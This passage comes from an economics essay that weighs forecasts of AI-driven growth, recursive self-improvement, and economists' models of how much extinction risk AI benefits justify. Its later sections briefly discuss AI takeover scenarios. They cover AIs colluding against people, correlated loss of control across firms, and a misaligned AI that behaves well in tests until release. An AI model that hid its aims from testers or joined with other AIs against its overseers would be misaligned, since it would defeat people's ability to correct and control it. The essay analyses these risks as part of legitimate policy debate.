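Their model still allows an explosion. If σ is below 1 and AI automates only part of research, growth need not explode, because human researchers remain the scarce input. If AI automates all of research, income in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. If σ is exactly 1, automating half the tasks in production and half in research can cause an explosion, provided that ideas raise output strongly. Economists who cite weak links against an explosion are therefore assuming both that σ is low and that people will keep doing some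 essential tasks.

Jones and Tonetti tried to work out when growth might accelerate by measuring past automation. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If the broad historical pattern continues, they project that growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes in their projection, but not until around 2060.

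These dates are tentative. The authors identified the tasks that firms had automated by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement." In an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they estimated that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labor and other factors combined. In the March version, they compare machines with labor alone and estimate a gap of at least 3 points.

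Critics mostly dispute the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario he attributes to Jones, because he thinks firms will automate the remaining tasks sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Historical evidence can't settle this disagreement, because no earlier technology could do every task, even in principle.

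### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not, because ideas usually get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, firms have needed more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

Let *r* be the number of times ability doubles when accumulated research effort doubles, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that twice the ability means twice the effort. If *r* is 1, ability keeps doubling at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes more. If the first doubling takes four months, a thousandfold gain takes about 13 months when *r* is 2, 25 months when it is 1.2, 40 months when it is 1, and 18 years when it is 0.7. This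 assumes that *r* stays constant, which is unlikely over so large a range.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took seriously the possibility of an explosion through better software alone, without more computer chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite their work for the narrower point that if the number of researchers stays fixed and AI does not help them, past discoveries do not make new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate. An explosion would therefore have to come from AI doing research or from the money AI earns.

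Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI is to an acceleration that could sustain itself without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, or *r*. They put it at about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a model needs to reach a given ability) have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in ability from better algorithms. They find that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. The third is the extra research effort that each point brings. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point.

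The observed figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate is right and the whole gain happened in that period, it works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

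Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests, because other published inputs give quite different answers. They mention a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year once one counts every stage of building a model. A survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers. Putting these numbers into the same formula gives the following results, where anything above 1 means a self-sustaining acceleration:

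| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | AI makes researchers 2 times as productive | AI makes researchers 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The highest result combines the two most generous estimates and assumes that research effort still only triples each year. If effort has been growing faster, as it probably has since companies began running many coding agents, the result is lower. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI had not crossed the threshold by September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also think each point now adds more to research than it used to, so AI may cross it later.

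Weak links apply to AI research too. If AI makes a researcher four times faster at half of the job and σ is 0.5, the whole job gets done only 1.6 times faster. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A thousand automated researchers, however capable, might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers make up for scarce computers, but the results are inconclusive.

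Progress may also come in short bursts. Suppose that building a model involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process becomes nearly free, the other accounts for almost all of the cost, and further improvements to the first barely reduce the total. Some processes also have limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

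### What the AI companies report

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, was starting to happen across the industry. The companies' figures show AI doing much more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues relay Anthropic's report that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months.

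All of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and none of them measures the speed of progress directly. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean producing eight times as much knowledge. A hundredfold rise in the use of AI shows that OpenAI expects it to be valuable, but the rise could have started from a very small share. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI than without it, though they believed it had made them faster.

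Anthropic itself has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This is compatible with Amodei's statement, because AI can help improve AI, as computers have helped engineers design computers for decades, without helping enough to keep progress accelerating.

Forecasters are divided as well. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good prediction record, gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. These estimates are compatible, since an AI might be able to build a successor without tripling the pace of progress.

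### Why Hanson expects a much faster economy

Hanson thinks growth could become much faster. In a 2000 paper he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of "growth modes," periods in which output doubled at a roughly steady rate. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years in recent industrial times. Each mode was roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next transition were similar, he suggested, output might eventually double in a matter of days. He said the data supported this only weakly.

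Jones and Hanson disagree partly because they use records of different lengths. Jones starts in 1870. Average American income has grown by about 2 percent a year since then, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived, which makes continued growth at that rate seem likely. Hanson goes back two million years, over which growth has changed speed abruptly at least twice. The longer record is better evidence that such changes are possible, but two transitions are too few to predict the size of the next one, and figures for prehistoric output are little more than informed guesses about population.

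In terms of the weak-link model, Hanson describes an economy with no weak links left. The ems in his book can do any mental work a person can, and factories can make more of the computers that run them. Labor is then no longer scarce, and the economy can grow about as fast as its machines can reproduce themselves. Hanson still rejects foom because he expects this acceleration to come from many firms trading with one another, which need not widen any one project's lead.

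Still, Hanson's forecast should make the worriers' case easier to believe. In *The Age of Em* he suggests that the economy might double every month or so. Laws and institutions built for an economy that doubles every fifteen years would then have to deal with roughly 180 years' worth of change each year, and Hanson is more confident than most people that they would cope.

### Why Cowen expects slow adoption

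Cowen gave his reasons on *Marginal Revolution* in February 2025. He wrote that much of the American economy consists of sectors that are slow to adopt new technology, such as government, health care and education. Because of Baumol's cost disease, these sectors grow as a share of the economy while the efficient ones get cheaper. He also argued that better AI makes human obstacles matter more. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, progress is limited by how quickly regulators can approve them. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics gave the similar example of clinical trials when he spoke to Persuasion in 2026. Unlike some who make this argument, Garicano expects AI to be about as big a change as the industrial revolution.

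Company data so far support Cowen. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. Opposition from local residents also helped stop at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

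Cowen's argument is strongest for hospitals and schools and weakest for AI companies. A company that improves its own software needs no regulator's approval, employs people who are eager to use AI, and can usually check within days whether a change worked. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this case, in which AI becomes much better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms while the wider economy changes slowly. Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth could be correct even if AI companies were going through something like an intelligence explosion.

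New firms could also get around slow ones. A hospital may take twenty years to reorganize, but a company that starts with AI doctors, in a country that permits them, does not have to reorganize. Cowen might answer that patients, insurers and licensing boards are obstacles too. Economists seem to disagree about questions like these more than about the technology. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

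### How the forecasts have changed

Hanson estimated in 2012, based on what researchers told him about progress in their own fields, that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. He still thought so when he spoke to AI Impacts in 2019. He said that people had been just as impressed by demonstrations in earlier booms, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. He also argued that if AI was about halfway to human level after many decades, it was very unlikely to go the rest of the way within five years. This argument assumes a fairly steady pace, which an intelligence explosion would change.

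In the same interview, Hanson dismissed surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 40 or 50 years. The researchers gave dates about twice as far away for when most people would lose their jobs. Hanson took this as a sign of confusion, because computers that could do everything more cheaply would soon be doing it. On Cowen's view the answers are consistent, since firms can take decades to adopt technology that is already available. The two men's reasons for calm conflict, because if Hanson is right about adoption, capable AI will change the economy quickly.

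It is unclear whether Hanson now expects such AI sooner than he once did. Under a 2026 post on his blog, one reader remarked that he had once put it decades or centuries away and seemed to have changed his mind, and another asked whether he now expected it sooner. An unsigned reply, probably his, said only that there was nothing about timescales in the post. His earlier forecast looks much too long given the progress of the last few years.

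Cowen's view of the technology has changed. In early 2023 he described AI as a predictive language model that did not think. In April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model, he wrote on *Marginal Revolution* that he considered it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. He added that AGI would not be much of a social event in itself, because people would need a long time to learn to use it well. His growth forecast has barely moved. In a talk summarized in 2026, he still expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. He no longer relies on limits to what AI can do, so nearly all of his case for slow change now depends on the bottlenecks.

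### Why slow growth does not rule out doom

Growth figures measure economic output, and an AI could do terrible harm without producing much. Jones uses his own model to make this point, arguing that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks," because damage to one essential link damages everything that depends on it. His examples are criminals who use AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

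In this formula, losing a task can reduce output far more than adding to it can raise output. If a task accounts for 2 percent of costs and σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of it raises total output by about 2 percent. An attack that cuts the task to a tenth of its normal level lowers total output by about 15 percent, and one that stops it completely lowers output to zero. The last figure is too pessimistic because real economies usually find substitutes in time. But anyone who argues that weak links will limit growth from AI has to accept that they also make sabotage more effective.

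Jones also told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that a world in which AI greatly speeds up innovation may also be one in which existential risks are real. In his slides he works out what avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth. American regulators typically value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, even if nobody cares about future generations. Jones admits that the calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, but he still considers the risk worth a large expense, even though he expects slow growth for decades.

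Slow adoption offers some protection. An AI that needs money, factories and robots to take power will have less access to them if businesses adopt AI slowly, and people will have more time to notice what it is doing. This helps most against a gradual loss of control, and much less against an AI that needs only a network connection or a person who needs only instructions for making a virus.

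## Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty against precaution

Cowen's forecast of slow adoption could turn out wrong within a few years. He has another argument for going ahead with AI, which he thinks holds even if nobody can forecast anything. He made it in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history," posted on *Marginal Revolution* on March 27, 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The Free Press later reprinted the post as "There Is No Turning Back on AI."

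### The argument of the essay

Cowen wrote the essay as a reflection, so his premises need some sorting. They come to roughly this:

1. Americans have lived through unusually calm decades, with little radical technological change, and the calm will end soon with or without AI.
2. Nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology beyond the short term.
3. Every detailed story about where AI will lead is therefore unlikely, including the stories that end in extinction, and deserves little weight.
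4. Past technologies such as fire and the printing press did harm as well as good, but people were right to adopt them.
5. Stopping AI would give up large benefits without bringing the calm back.

He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

Cowen's main example is the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that it would make the scientific revolution possible, or that it would spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He also suspects that long arguments about the future mislead people, because it is easier to describe how the world might be destroyed than how a complicated new world might hold together. The longer people reason about an open future, the gloomier they get. He recommends "radical agnosticism" instead of arguing with the worriers on their own terms. He isn't against safety research, though,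 and has funded some through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

In a tweet the next day (preserved on upcarta), Smith called the essay very good but questioned its first premise, saying that radical technological change had been under way for more than a decade. Cowen's argument can survive this objection, because it requires only the weaker claim that the world would be dangerous without AI too.

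Cowen's other premises support three separate claims: that nobody can know the probability of doom, that doom is unlikely, and that acting is better than waiting. He moves quickly between these claims, and most of his critics dispute the inferences from one to another.

### Does ignorance make doom unlikely?

Not knowing how likely doom is does not make it unlikely. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the mistake of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He pointed out that people had long made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive, assuming it was far away because they had no idea when it would come.

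Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and considered three. The first is that things rarely kill off humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume a very low probability. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that any estimate should start there. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on which cases one counts. A hundred major inventions have not killed everyone, but on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one, and each time the older species disappeared. Neither record is a close match for AI. The base rate of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a species that had died out could not be around to count its own extinction.

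The second version is that there are many possible futures and extinction is only one of them. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, traders, missionaries or long dead, and anyone who listed a hundred such possibilities could claim a 1 percent chance that the aliens would kill us. A longer list would make the chance smaller. The method fails because the possibilities may not be equally likely or equally specific.

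The third version is that an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander's counterexample comes from early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance has the same problem as the list of aliens. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance of being true. But the chance of extinction then depends on how the possibilities are listed, since it gets a half if they are extinction and survival, and a third if they are extinction, loss of control and neither. His estimate that AI has a 33 percent chance of causing extinction comes from thinking about the arguments, as any estimate must.

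Cowen is right that any particular account of how AI kills everyone probably won't happen, because each detail added to a story makes it less likely. But many different accounts end in extinction, and their probabilities add up. If there were a hundred equally likely futures and thirty ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 30 percent, even though each future had only a 1 percent chance.

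Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies to Cowen's essay line by line in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*. He agrees with Cowen about nearly every other technology, including GPT-4. His worry does not depend on any particular scenario. If people create something faster and more intelligent than themselves that can copy itself, and someone gives it a goal, he expects it to gain control of the future one way or another. He thinks broad predictions of this kind are often possible. Early humans could not have foreseen cities, but someone who saw them master fire might have guessed that they would come to dominate other animals. A reader of his post adds that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

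Mowshowitz argues that under true agnosticism most possible minds would not share our values, and most possible arrangements of the universe would be worthless. But companies don't pick minds at random. They train AIs on human writing, test them and discard the ones customers dislike. Whether that is enough to make AIs share our values is the question of misalignment, the second of the four steps in the argument for doom. Neither Cowen nor Mowshowitz can avoid that question by appealing to uncertainty.

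### Cowen's demand for a model

Cowen also objected to how the AI worriers made their case. In a May 2023 EconTalk interview, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he wanted to see a mathematical model of how the world would end. People who worry about epidemics or climate change have models that others can test against data, and he urged the AI worriers to publish in peer-reviewed journals as those researchers do.

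This demand for a model is reasonable but fits badly with the essay. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, a model of them would be of little use, so anyone who asks for one must think that some prediction is possible.

People worried about AI doom have produced several partial answers. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. He put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Also in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues presented a proof at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that in a broad class of decision problems, keeping one's options open is the best strategy for most goals. That supports the idea that AIs with very different goals might all seek power. But the proof is about ideal decision-makers, and it does not show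 that the systems companies train will behave like them.

Nobody has a tested model of the whole process, and perhaps nobody could. The same is true of nuclear war. Physicists can model a warhead, but no equation predicts whether a government will decide to build one, and people still take the danger seriously. Since Cowen's interview, economists have published peer-reviewed models of AI risk, but these take the probability of disaster as an input, so they can help decide how to respond to a given risk but not estimate how large it is.

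### Acting or waiting

Even if nobody knows the probability, there may be a reason to wait. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a decision open until one knows more. It matters most when one of the choices is irreversible.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and does 1,000 in harm if it is not, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is not. Adopting it now is worth 95 minus 50, or 45 on average, so a society that must decide today should go ahead. Now suppose society can wait ten years, which reduces the value of everything by a fifth. If it always learns during the wait whether the technology is dangerous, it adopts only the safe kind, and waiting is worth 76. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth only 36. Waiting is better if the ten years give at least a 23 percent chance of detecting the danger.

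Uncertainty therefore justifies delay only if the harm would be irreversible and people would learn something useful while they wait. Mowshowitz assumes they would learn something useful. In the essay, Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that the calm is ending anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option. Mowshowitz replies that if everyone must eventually board some plane, they should work on airplane safety first.

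But the harms of precaution are hard to predict too. A world that stops AI might go without treatments for cancer or a defense against the next pandemic. It might also give governments new powers that they never give up, which is a large part of what Cowen fears. Nobody in 1450 could have predicted the harm of banning the printing press. Smaller measures have also had surprising effects. Gans (2024) cites a study that found patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. Mowshowitz himself concedes that most of the technologies people have managed to suppress were good ones.

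This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that uncertainty alone justifies a halt. But it is equally damaging to Cowen's conclusion, since the effects of building AI are as hard to foresee as the effects of stopping it. People need some difference between the two options to choose one. Comparing the worst outcome of each, a common rule for decisions without probabilities, doesn't provide that difference, because humanity could die out with AI or without it. Without AI, the cause could be a virus that AI would have helped to stop.

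People who worry about AI doom point out that extinction is irreversible. A mistaken pause can be ended, though too late for those who died waiting for a cure. Cowen relies on history. In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, he argues that because the distant effects of most actions are unpredictable, societies should aim for sustained economic growth, which reliably makes people better off. Mowshowitz reads Cowen's essay as an application of that book, and would accept the argument as long as people remain in charge of what grows. They might not if someone built the machine I. J. Good described, which designs better machines.

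Governments also have choices between halting AI development and plunging ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the debate to the one over Covid, when some people wanted endless lockdowns and others wanted no precautions. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he proposes a crash program of research on alignment (getting AIs to pursue the aims their makers intend), like the American program that sped up vaccines. Cowen's grants suggest that he accepts some of this, but he doesn't say how much would be enough.

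### Jones on how much risk growth is worth

Economists can at least calculate how large a risk a given benefit would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does so with a simple model, which a peer-reviewed journal published the following year. He supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but that each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society can stop whenever it likes. It should continue until

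v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here *c* is consumption per person, *u(c)* is the well-being someone gets from a year at that level, and *u′(c)* is the extra well-being from one more dollar. The ratio *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption per person is around $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. Another year of AI raises consumption by *g* but carries a probability δ of losing something worth *v*. The extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × *v* is less than *g*.

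If AI produced growth of 10 percent a year, the break-even risk today would be 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Above that, society should stop at once. Below it, the decision depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an additional dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, so it drops to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

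If the risk is 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10. At γ = 1, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. At γ = 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when people are just 57 percent richer, so society stops after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk. At γ = 3, it stops after about two and a half years. Jones says he made up the annual risks for illustration. At 2 percent a year, he finds that society should never start, whichever value of γ is right.

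In a second version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI, and the benefits follow over time. Jones compares total well-being without AI, *U₀*, with total well-being if AI goes well, *U₁*. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below a cut-off:

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

He assumes growth of 2 percent a year and a death rate of 1 percent a year without AI. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept.

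| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, and AI halves death rates | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, and AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, unlimited riches would justify a risk of only about 7 percent. A year of life at consumption *c* is then worth 7 − 1/*c* in Jones's units, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth improves a year of life by only a sixth. If people would otherwise stay at today's level, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring them much of the way anyway, which halves the cut-off to about 7 percent.

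This ceiling does not apply to longer life, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction. Most of the large numbers in the table come from the assumption that AI halves death rates, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. If someone accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent and thinks γ is at least 2, the case for going ahead depends mostly on medicine.

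In Jones's formula, the less AI adds to growth, the less risk it justifies, which creates a difficulty for Cowen. With his forecast of 2.5 percent growth and no change in death rates, the cut-off is about 3.4 percent if γ is 1, 0.8 percent if it is 2, and 0.4 percent if it is 3. Cowen could answer that an AI with such modest effects is also unlikely to kill anyone, or that it would save many lives. If it halved death rates, the cut-off would be 26 percent at his growth rate with γ at 2. But both answers are forecasts of the kind he says nobody can make.

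Giving more weight to future generations can make the model more or less cautious. When Jones discounts the future much less, the cut-off for unlimited consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7 percent to 3 percent. But if AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the cut-off from 30 percent to 91 percent, because future people live longer too. This result relies on adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Readers who would not gamble humanity's existence for longer lives may reasonably see the result as an objection to the method.

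The model leaves out two considerations that favor caution. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. It also does not let society wait while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden added such pauses in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "The AI Dilemma". In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

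### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones later asked what to do if companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, which is the situation Cowen thinks we are in. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has people choose how much of their income to spend on lowering a risk that arrives once, in about ten years. If *s* is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

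s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption (about 180 in the United States). Even with a low guess of 0.01 for η and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

Under his main assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best share falls to 8.3 percent. He also drew the uncertain numbers at random ten million times, with the initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent. These calculations ignore future generations. Counting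 one future generation the size of today's population raises the main estimate to 29.5 percent.

For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount for AI is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

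Cowen would be right to spend nothing in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With Jones's main assumptions about the effectiveness of spending, the best amount is zero only if the risk is below roughly 0.3 percent. Cowen calls doom a "distant possibility" without giving a number, and the phrase could describe a risk on either side of that threshold, such as 3 percent or 0.03 percent.

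The weakest input is effectiveness, since nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys. The results are also only as reliable as the ranges Jones chose. Still, using ranges for unknown inputs is more useful than refusing to estimate. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* acknowledged the huge uncertainty about the inputs and advised economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

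### Learning while adopting

Jones's models include little about how people might learn more about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) center their model on this learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Cowen drew attention to an early version of the paper in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2023), a few months after his essay.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. With their numbers, the probability of disaster starts at 20 percent and, if nothing goes wrong, falls to about 8 percent after twenty years and 3 percent after forty.

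In the simplest case, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Q_N* and *Q_O* are the outputs of the new and old technologies. The product μλη, which starts at 0.5 percent, is the yearly chance of a disaster that the sector cannot escape. Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains the loss, which is the future output of the old technology plus the damage from the new one beyond what it produces. The growth rates of the two technologies are *g_N* and *g_O*, ρ is the discount rate, and *d* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output.

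Acemoglu and Lensman assume a discount rate of 4 percent and damages of one to five times output. They find that society should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In the model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities and faster growth makes a disaster worse. For a sector where *d* is 3, the loss in the bracket at the start is about 190 times the sector's annual output when growth is 2.6 percent, and about 1,050 times when it is 3.8 percent. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of a fast-growing technology's value lies in the distant future. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller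 than the benefit.

The jump from 190 to 1,050 is partly due to the chosen discount rate. With growth of 3.8 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, harm a century away counts nearly as much as harm today. The model also does not work if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it cannot handle the 10 percent growth that Jones considers.

Private firms in the model adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Taxes would have to differ by sector to work fully, since firms may lose least in the sectors where they can do the most harm to others.

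Cowen would reject two of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. One is that the old technology stays safe and its output grows steadily however long people wait, since he says such lasting calm is not available. The other is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that many misuses become apparent before a technology is widespread, but they also mention that early adoption might teach people more. Gans argues that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is often better, particularly when they can reverse it. His argument is persuasive for biased hiring software or bad medical advice, but much less so for an AI that could take control, because people would have to learn from near misses and then still be able to withdraw the system.

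Testing lets regulators learn about an AI before its general use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI at once or must try it out in a restricted setting, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They find that taxes cannot replace this process, because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Their proposal would work well for dangers that appear in tests, but a misaligned AI that behaved well until its release would pass.

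## Whether law, contracts and competition could keep powerful AIs in check

Hanson thinks people can restrain AIs after release as well as test them beforehand. Societies already use competition, reputation, property and law to restrain powerful, clever and sometimes disloyal people, such as generals, chief executives and hired experts. He expects the same methods to work on AIs.

### AIs in human roles

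In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that most harm people do to one another happens within relationships, such as those between employer and employee, customer and supplier, or one army and another. If AIs take over these roles, he expects them to hurt people mostly through the same relationships and to face the usual limits. Employers and landlords can exploit people only so far before workers and tenants leave, and each army has to take the others into account. AIs may be smarter than people, but they will have AI competitors, and people will have AI advisers. Hanson adds that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people don't seem much worse off for it.

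Hanson treats loss of control the same way. If an AI that schedules cabs for a taxi firm stops sending them, the firm will notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies. But owners and governments have long faced coups by human managers and officers, and he thinks the usual defenses are good enough. He also thinks outsiders have little at stake, because a company that loses control of its AI mostly hurts its own investors. For cars, planes and nuclear plants, which can hurt bystanders, he relies on liability and insurance.

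The army is the weakest of these examples. If a country loses control of its army, its neighbors have good reason to worry, and no insurer could cover the resulting losses.

Hanson's reasoning also assumes that failures come one at a time. Suppose 100 companies each face a 1 percent chance a year of losing control of their AI. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million, and everyone else can deal with the few that happen. If all 100 companies run copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, the chance that they all fail together could be as high as 1 percent. Christiano (2019) warned in *What failure looks like* of a "correlated automation failure" from which society could not recover. Correlated failures are a more realistic worry for AIs than for human managers because only a few companies supply the best models.

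Competition between AIs protects people only if the AIs don't join forces against them. Yudkowsky expects them to, which Hanson finds implausible. Hanson's critics point to colonial history: European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves. In Hanson's favor, AIs start out working for the rival owners who built them, whereas the colonists came from outside and had no obligations to the locals.

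### The argument for waiting

Hanson does not think AI control is unimportant. He told AI Impacts that AI will deserve a fair bit of effort at some point. His argument concerns when to make that effort:

1. The methods that control a machine, a firm or a weapon depend on its details.
2. Nobody will know the details of powerful AI until such systems do concrete tasks in which losing control matters.
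3. Money invested now will pay for much more analysis later.
4. So most of the work should wait, unless starting early has some special advantage.

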